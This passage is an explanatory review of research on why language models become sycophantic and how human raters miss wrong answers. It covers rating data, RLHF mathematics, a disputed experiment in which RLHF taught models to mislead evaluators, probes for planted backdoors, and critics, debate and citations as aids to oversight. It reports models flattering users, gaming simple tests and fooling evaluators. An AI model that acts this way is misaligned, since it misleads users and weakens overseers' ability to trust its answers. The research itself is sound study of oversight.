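Invalid claims are a better test of flattery. On Chatbot Arena, a margin of +23.4 means that when two answers to an invalid moral claim differed in agreeability, voters chose the less agreeable one at most 38% of the time. In Community Alignment, raters chose the less agreeable answer at least 51% of the time, which is barely better than chance but does not reward flattery. Agreeing with invalid moral claims can have consequences for the user, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) linked sycophantic AI to weaker prosocial intentions.

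Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ so much because the raters had different roles. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever answer they like. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a project about values. As the stakes of the conversation went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Votes favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement, which is where an approval-seeking model would be expected to agree. These patterns are hard to reconcile with a general human taste for flattery. They suggest that how strongly votes favour agreement depends on who votes, what they are voting about and the instructions they receive.

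### What training does with the lean

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when training optimises a fixed reward. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The exact solution to the RLHF objective gives each answer a weight of e^(β·r), where β is the optimisation pressure, so the probability of agreement changes by

P(agree after training) − P(agree before) = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

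The covariance, Cov, is taken over the starting model's answers to the prompt and is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights than correcting ones. Z is the average weight, which is always positive. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive. Since A can only be 0 or 1, the covariance simplifies, and the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting chance of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. At low pressure, the sign depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting.

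Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward of 1 while every correcting answer has a reward of 0. At a pressure of 1, agreeing answers get a weight of e, or about 2.72, and correcting answers get a weight of 1. The weighted totals are 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for agreeing answers and 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 for correcting ones, so the model agrees 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.70) = 54% of the time. At a pressure of 2, the weight of agreeing answers rises to 7.39, and the model agrees 76% of the time. The table adds two other reward gaps and shows, for each gap, the share of votes the agreeing answer would win under the Bradley-Terry formula.

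| Reward gap | Votes won by the agreeing answer | Agreement at β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| 0.36 | 59% | 30% | 38% | 47% | 56% |
| −1 | 27% | 30% | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The middle row uses the 59% found in HH-RLHF and on Chatbot Arena, as if that share applied to every false belief and every pair of answers. Even this modest bias would nearly double the model's agreement under strong pressure. The bottom row shows that the same training can reduce sycophancy when the reward favours correction.

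Real votes are less even, and a majority for agreement does not guarantee a positive reward gap, so the vote margin alone does not determine which way training will push. Shapira and colleagues show that if the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's preferences, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. (The log-odds of a probability q are the natural logarithm of q / (1 − q).) In an invented example, nine-tenths of the agreeing answers win 65% of their votes against correcting answers, while the other tenth are so crude that they win one in a thousand. Agreement wins 58.5% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds are −0.13, so the average reward is lower for agreeing than for correcting.

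Under strong pressure, even the average reward can mislead. Suppose every correcting answer from the 30% model gets a reward of 1. One in a hundred agreeing answers, perhaps an unusually eloquent one, gets 5, and the rest get 0. The average reward is then 1 for correction and 0.05 for agreement. At a pressure of 0.5, agreement falls to 22%, but at a pressure of 2 it rises to 93%, almost all of it from the answers rewarded with 5.

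### Do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured how often a positive reward gap occurs in practice. They took questions from standard knowledge tests and added pressure from a user. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer and says she isn't sure. In others, she objects to the model's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. In roughly 30–40% of prompts, the average reward was higher for agreeing with the error than for correcting it. The share was similar across reward models from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

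This also means that correction earned the higher reward in most of the prompts. The 30–40% may be partly an effect of style. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and one told the model to support the user's view without admitting that it could be wrong. Reward models may score the resulting encouraging or assertive tone higher, regardless of content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Also, not every question is factual, as one is about the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

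They then tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts whether optimisation makes a model agree more or less. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more optimisation pressure. If every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one, a model that agrees 30% of the time would agree after selection with probability 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% with N = 4. In the experiment, agreement rose with N on prompts where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. The answers used to measure the gap came from a second model, so the prediction carried over from one model's answers to another's. Reinforcement learning also produced a version of the model that was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version before that training.

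Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer endorsing a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the worked example the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward gap and brings agreement back to 30%. Of all the models that agree no more than the starting model did, the corrected one stays closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. However, the penalty does nothing about the original 30%. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement, including the implicit kind, and knows when the user is wrong. Training may find answers that fool the detector. Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score in 2024, but Shapira and colleagues did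 not train a model with their own version.

### When people judge answers to their own questions

A rater may reward agreement with an error because she finds the agreeing answer kinder to the user, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. Or she may share the belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct to her. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs make the problem worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who thinks that muscle turns into fat is likely to ask a question that assumes it, and then to mark down an answer that contradicts it. An independent rater may not share the mistake.

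Thumbs-up ratings are the purest case of people judging answers to their own questions, and users bring their own misconceptions to the rating. Chatbot Arena voters also judge answers to their own prompts, unlike InstructGPT's contractors. People rating answers to their own questions may be more likely to reward flattery. That would help explain the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after adding thumbs data to the reward, but this is weak evidence because it is a single case and other things changed too.

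The margins from Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't confirm or rule out the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues either. They cover votes between pairs of answers rather than thumbs, and participants in Community Alignment also began their own conversations, yet showed little preference for agreement. A direct test would have the users who wrote a set of prompts and independent raters judge the same answers, and would compare how often each group prefers agreement with an error. Shapira and colleagues did not run such a test.

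### Agreement from written criteria and user profiles

Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily remove the bias toward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria still rewarded it, including those for social harmony, which favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

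The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 30,823 prompts. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a judge scored them against the criteria, and training favoured answers that scored above their group's average. For each of 20 values, one copy was trained with criteria that emphasised the value and another with criteria that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained towards the opposites, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10, and by the end it was positive for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

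A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so the criteria accounted for only a small part of the behaviour. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. For 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment supports the claim that training amplifies a bias in the reward, and shows that a well-meant instruction can introduce such a bias without any human votes.

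Models can become more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from fictional users, each written to invite agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, and a long conversation about maths and science reduced agreement by 1.45 points. Products that store information about their users may therefore be more sycophantic than tests without a profile suggest.

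Without a profile, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when she seemed open to it. An approval-seeking model would show a difference in this direction, but so would a model that habitually gives way to insistent wording. The messages from open and closed users also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't establish which of the two these models had learned.

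### How sycophantic were models before preference training?

Most companies release only finished models, which makes it hard to see when a behaviour first appeared. Yang and colleagues used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small open models whose developers had published versions from successive stages of training. As with InstructGPT, the developers first trained a base model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained it on preferences, using direct preference optimisation or a closely related method.

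The researchers measured sycophancy in three ways. First, they objected to a model's correct answers to maths or medical questions, sometimes with a made-up citation, and recorded how often it switched to a wrong answer. Second, they gave the model a user's stated opinions and recorded how often it sided with the user, where 50% would be neutral. Third, they used ELEPHANT to score personal advice for validating the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting doubtful assumptions. The table gives the scores immediately before and after preference training.

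| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

In every comparison, the earlier version already scored at least 92% as high as the later one. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Supervised fine-tuning often raised it more. For OLMo 3, it increased the share of open-ended advice that validated the user from 26.4% to 83.9%, compared with 19.3% for answers written by people.

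The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training in some cases, because much of each score was already present in the base model. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's base model sided with the user 72.1% of the time. Fine-tuning then added 12.7 points and preference training 7.2, so preference training contributed over a third of the total rise up to that stage. Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On online forum posts where readers judged that the poster had behaved badly, preference training made OLMo 3 validate the poster more often (from 74.0% to 87.6%) but accept the poster's framing of the story less often (from 87.7% to 70.5%).

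OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training. So a model's tendency to side with users can grow in a stage that uses no votes.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for sycophancy. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed answers that sided with a user and answers that did not, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Per example, fine-tuning data and preference training data scored about equally on this measure, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all from fine-tuning.

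It is unclear how much of this is sycophancy. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top-scoring datasets are mostly maths and programming exercises, including one about a Mr. Johnson who wants to weigh his cows. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track a friendly, personal style. Adding it to OLMo 3's internal activity barely increased sycophancy in its written answers, although it had a clear effect on the other two models. The scores before and after each training stage are better evidence because they measure what the models did.

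### Who chose the preferred answers?

Yang and colleagues suggest that human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than developers' choices of training data do. Their three models are an odd basis for that conclusion, because human votes did not directly determine which answers those models learned to prefer.

*Tulu 3* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the highest-scoring answer was then paired as the preferred one with a lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. That paper also proposes a method that needs no judge, in which a small model writes the preferred answer and an even smaller model writes the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is usually better.

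*Olmo 3* (2025) describes using two kinds of preference pairs. In one, an answer from Qwen3 32B always counts as better than one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size. In the other, a GPT model judges the answers. For SmolLM3, Yang and colleagues list Tülu 3's preference data and a version of it with answers from the same two Qwen models. A Qwen pair doesn't show which answer a person would have preferred, and it teaches a model to agree with users only if the larger Qwen model agrees more than the smaller one does.

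Human votes may have had an influence earlier on, because much of the fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. If those models had learned to flatter from human votes, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 could have picked up the habit by imitating their answers, and the flattery would then show up as an effect of fine-tuning. GPT-4o's ratings may also reflect the feedback that OpenAI used to train it.

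Yang and colleagues did run one small check on human votes, using pairs of Reddit replies where users had voted for one over the other. The more popular reply scored higher on the sycophancy direction in 52% to 53% of pairs. That lean is about as weak as the one in Community Alignment, and the same doubts about what the direction measures apply.

### How far the findings are compatible

The three studies are compatible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human votes favour agreement slightly overall and heavily in some situations. Shapira and colleagues show that training strengthens the reward's lean, whether towards agreement or away from it. Yang and colleagues found that preference training sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it, as one would expect if the preferred answers were more agreeable for some kinds of prompt than for others. The fit is only rough, because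 Yang and colleagues did not measure reward gaps on their test prompts.

The formula from Shapira and colleagues also explains why small increases in agreement need careful reading. The change in agreement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's starting rate of agreement, so it shrinks as p approaches 1. A reward gap of 1 at a pressure of 1 raises a model from 30% agreement to 54%, but raises one that starts at 92% only to 97%. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on the opinion test doubles the odds of agreeing, and the same change in odds would take a model from 30% to 47%. Preference training can therefore favour agreement quite strongly and still add few points, if fine-tuning has already made the model agree most of the time.

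The claim that votes are the main origin of sycophancy is the least secure of the three. Votes were not the main direct cause in these small open models, since their preference data came from other models and most of the behaviour was present before they were trained on it. The claim remains open for commercial models trained on large numbers of human votes and thumbs ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured votes but did not train a model on them, and Yang and colleagues studied training that used no human votes. An experiment could settle the question by training copies of one fine-tuned model on the same pairs of answers, with labels from the people who wrote the prompts for one copy, from independent raters for another, and from a language model for a third.

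## When do raters take a wrong answer for a right one?

A rater who wants the correct answer can still vote for a wrong one because it looks right. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous drug combination at a glance where a patient sees two unfamiliar names. The patient could look the drugs up, but perhaps not in the few minutes a rater has. Raters also need tools to find some errors. For example, a program that adds up a column wrongly may look fine until someone runs it. Like inattention, a lack of knowledge, time or tools lowers the detection rate only towards one half, but a wrong answer's confident tone can push it below that.

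A false positive is a wrong answer that a rater accepts as correct. In an invented example, a model is right half the time, and raters accept 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 200 answers, they accept 80 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so 27% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the wrong answers become more convincing and raters accept 48% of them, approval rises from 55% to 64%, even though the model is right no more often than before, and 37.5% of the accepted answers are now wrong.

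### Confident wording hides errors

A single vote combines which errors people notice with how much those errors matter to them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured the two separately. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed least about factual errors, which take work to check. Their agreement was 0.64 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to see.

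To check whether crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text false. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then let it influence how they judge the details. The same habit could lead raters to miss errors in a polished answer.

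The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to write either with authority or with caution, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

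A model could therefore raise its ratings by sounding sure, though it is less clear by how much. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but good answers may also deserve to sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways too. They also acknowledge that their own labels, which they used as the standard of truth, were not strictly unbiased.

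### Experts and lay readers

Readers without medical training can mistake inaccurate answers to health questions for good ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site. Four physicians then judged whether each answer was accurate, and the 44% that received mostly "maybe" or "no" verdicts were classed as low-accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 lay participants judged a mix of low-accuracy AI answers, more accurate AI answers and doctors' answers. They found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as inclined to follow the advice.

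One question was whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A lay reader could easily think the model's answer was more careful.

Participants in the first experiment also guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50–53% of the time, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The three groups of answers did not differ significantly in length, sentiment or a standard readability score, so these features probably don't explain the ratings. However, the low-accuracy group includes answers that the physicians were only unsure about, so some of the lay approval may have been deserved.

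*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a newer but much smaller comparison, is consistent with this. Ten lay people and five physicians rated several models' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The lay raters scored every model favourably, with little difference between models. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians had scored them as more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians had scored them as more accurate. Neither pattern is reliable with so few raters, but together they give no reason to expect lay ratings to follow accuracy in the same way for every model.

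Medical training helps, but doctors can disagree about whether an answer contains an error. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) used 70 medication questions that staff had sent to a German hospital's drug information centre. Three doctors compared the centre's replies with answers from ChatGPT 3.5 without knowing which was which.

| Rater's professional experience | ChatGPT answers in which the rater found a factual error |
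|---|---|
| 1 year | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 32.9% |
| 23 years | 55.7% |

The most experienced doctor found errors in 39 answers, and the doctor with four years' experience found them in only 23. Because there was only one doctor at each level, the differences may reflect how strict each doctor was rather than how experienced. Yet all three preferred the centre's replies overall. Raters who disagree about which answers contain errors can still pick the better side if it is clearly better. ChatGPT 3.5 was an early model, and the centre's replies were drafted by physicians and approved by a senior colleague. When two answers are closer in quality, the vote may depend on the errors that doctors disagree about.

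The evidence is thinner for law. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters, argues that legal texts often need expert raters because others may misread ambiguities. It bases this on a 2019 study that did not compare how lawyers and clients judge a chatbot's advice. The guide also warns that similar experts may agree with each other while sharing a bias.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

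Raters' limits matter more if training makes a model's errors harder to spot, and Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF does this. Besides the programming task, they used a reading task in which the model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. Evaluators saw the question, the story and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. Few people can read that much in three minutes, so evaluators had to search for the relevant passage.

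The evaluators were qualified and had reason to be careful. The 35 people on the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten on the programming task were experienced in Python. All had passed a trial round and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF. Both tasks used small models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming.

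For the reading task, the researchers ran RLHF twice, each time with a different reward model. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the reward came from the two simple tests described earlier.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
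|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two options, which is worse than chance. They accepted far more wrong answers, but approval rose by only 6 points, which suggests that they also rejected more right answers. The trained model's arguments seem to have confused people as well as persuaded them.

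Evaluators' comments suggest why. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, or used invented evidence unrelated to the claim. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. One evaluator cited its made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after RLHF. Evaluators could no longer follow the code by reading it, so they relied on their own simple tests, which many faulty programs passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could more easily tell it was wrong because it was clearly laid out and failed the evaluator's first test.

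Several checks count against simpler explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not stopped trying. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading cases and for 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers instead trained on true correctness, the models became more accurate and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the convincing errors came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

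Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors without human judgement, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used probes on a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe scored 99.3% at detecting that planted deception, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment.

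### The bugs behind the reading result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report serious flaws in this experiment. They had planned to build on it and first reran its code for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But each trained model favored one letter, either A or B, and chose it for about 98% of questions. Even the original team's published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that had learned to read the stories would not do that, so they checked what information the models received.

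During RLHF, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The version trained on verdicts about similar questions had also been trained without the stories. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only reward arguments that sound good.

The language model received only the beginning of the story, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened and full versions, and it rated about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. In most cases, then, the model could only guess an answer and argue well for it.

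The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions, so the model sometimes had to write a program without knowing everything the program should do. It also limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have favoured short, dense programs. Dense code was one reason evaluators had trouble finding errors.

Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but removed most of the story again.

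| Run | What the models saw | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, repeated | Language model: start of the story; reward model: no story | Slightly lower than before | Yes |
| New model and instructions only | Same as above | Close to guessing | No |
| All corrections | Both: full story | 72%, up from 49% | No |

In the last run, with the story available, training on general human votes made the model much more accurate, which reverses the original finding for this setting. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information, but the pattern had already disappeared in their middle run, when the information was still missing. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed it, and they did not test which. They reply that an effect that disappears after such small changes is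 fragile whatever the cause.

The original authors said they had deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long text either, so a reward model without the story simulates realistic human supervision. They added that they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded deception as such, and that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never presented these limits as part of the design. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the text doesn't explain the omission. The comparison with hurried people is also inexact, because the evaluators in the human study had the story, though only for three minutes.

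The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They also consider the risk plausible for future models. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF, which uses paid raters, produces the effect, and that its numbers are probably much too large.

### What evidence is left

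Nobody has repeated the human evaluation, and the critique doesn't dispute that evaluators accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers in one reading setup. But the result now supports only the narrower conclusion that a model can learn to write arguments that fool people when the judge it trains against can't check them. It doesn't show that a model learns this when the judge has the relevant facts.

That narrower finding still matters for subjects in which raters know little. If raters can't check a diagnosis, a reward model trained on their votes has to learn from what they can see, such as tone and structure. But few real raters know as little as a judge who has never seen the story, so the size of the effect in the reading experiment is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

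The programming result has held up best. The study disclosed the flawed reward as part of that experiment's design and modelled it on tests that students really wrote, and the model received most problem descriptions in full. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off inputs explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun this task with corrections. This is still one experiment with ten evaluators and a small model, and a corrected rerun with new evaluators would be more useful than further argument.

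The probe's failure suggests that a detector of planted deception may not catch every convincing error, but it is not evidence that the trained models knew they were wrong. A model with planted deception writes bad code on cue, and its internal activity may well differ when it does so. A model that lacks half the problem description, or is not capable enough, may write a faulty program without anything inside it marking the program as faulty, which leaves no hidden knowledge for the probe to find. The human results also don't show that the models had a goal of misleading anyone, since learning to pass simple tests would produce the same programs.

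### Giving the rater a critic

If raters can't find an error, someone could point it out to them. Checking an objection is often easier than coming up with one. For example, a rater who would never have noticed that a program fails on an empty list can confirm it in seconds once told where to look.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers' measurements suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques.

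*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) applied the idea to code. Its model, CriticGPT, was trained with RLHF to describe problems in programs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. A critic trained on human preferences can have the same weakness as the model it criticises, because raters may approve of an objection that merely sounds expert.

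How much a critic helps depends on how it compares with the model under review. Suppose a rater finds 30% of errors alone, the critic identifies 60% of the rest, and the rater accepts 90% of the critic's valid objections. Together they catch 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 68% of errors. If a stronger model makes subtler errors, the rater alone might find only 10%.

| Share of remaining errors that the critic identifies | Errors caught by rater and critic together |
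|---|---|
| 30%, because the critic falls behind | 34% |
| 60%, as before | 59% |
| 80%, because the critic improves | 75% |

In the last row, the outcome depends little on the rater's own skill and almost entirely on the critic and on whether the rater can tell its valid objections from its false ones. A false objection can lead the rater to reject a right answer.

### Debate between two models

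In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with stories from the same collection as the reading task above. Only the debaters could read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

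Training the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate, even though persuasive arguments misled people in the reading experiment. In a debate, an opponent can expose a bad argument for the wrong answer, whereas a lone advocate becomes more convincing whichever answer it defends. Judges in the debate study also had a tool that marked whether a quotation appeared in the story, which made invented evidence much less useful. One of the reward models in the reading experiment was trained on verdicts from this debate study, but it had neither the opponent nor the quotation check. Chandna and colleagues make this point against the claim that the missing story reproduced the conditions of earlier work.

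Debate does not always work, though, as Parrish and colleagues found in an earlier study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The successful version also depends on debaters being able to quote from a text that settles the matter. A dispute about the best treatment for a patient may depend on clinical experience that neither side can quote. Wen and colleagues add that most research on aids for raters has not tested those aids on subtle, misleading errors, with the work of Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

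In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had language models of different abilities play games in which one side tries to mislead or outwit the other. From curves fitted to the results, they estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of it in general ability on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The estimate was 51.7% for debate but only 10.0% for finding a backdoor hidden in code, and the rates fell further for still stronger systems. The study used models as overseers and didn't measure human raters, but its estimates suggest that an overseer's success depends heavily on the task, and that success with debate doesn't carry over to code review.

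### Citations help, until they support a wrong answer

As a simpler aid, many products show sources next to the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. The system searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and used Llama 4 Scout to write its answers.

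Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Out of 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The sources were also informative. The system was right on 92.9% of questions when most physicians who rated the question saw support in at least one source, and on 65.8% when they did not.

The danger lies in the cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

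| Situation | Physician saw support in a source | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who had correctly answered a question in their own field before reading a wrong answer gave up their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they saw support for the wrong one. When they saw no support for it, they almost always kept their own.

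The study had few wrong answers in each group and did not randomize the citations. Wrong answers that seem well supported may come from harder questions, on which physicians were already less sure. Every physician also saw the AI's answer and its sources together, so the study can't separate their effects. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if raters use visible support as a shortcut for judging correctness. The shortcut works well as long as answers that look well supported are usually correct. A model trained to win approval could weaken that link by learning to cite sources that look relevant.

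In the same study, searching for sources raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 8.6 percentage points for Gemma 3, the weakest of five models, but by only 0.3 for GPT-5, from 92.7% to 93.0%. This hints that for a model that is already right so often, the main value of citations would be to help readers catch the remaining errors. But the physicians did worst on wrong answers when a source appeared to agree with the system.

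### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the answer instead of a person. Lean, a proof assistant, verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language. It accepts a step only if the step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, so an invalid proof fails the check however confident its tone or elegant its layout, and whatever led the model to write it.

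Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the author's claim in ordinary language. A theorem about all objects with a certain property is trivially true if the definition accidentally excludes every object, and Lean will accept its proof. But reading one statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than checking a long argument line by line.

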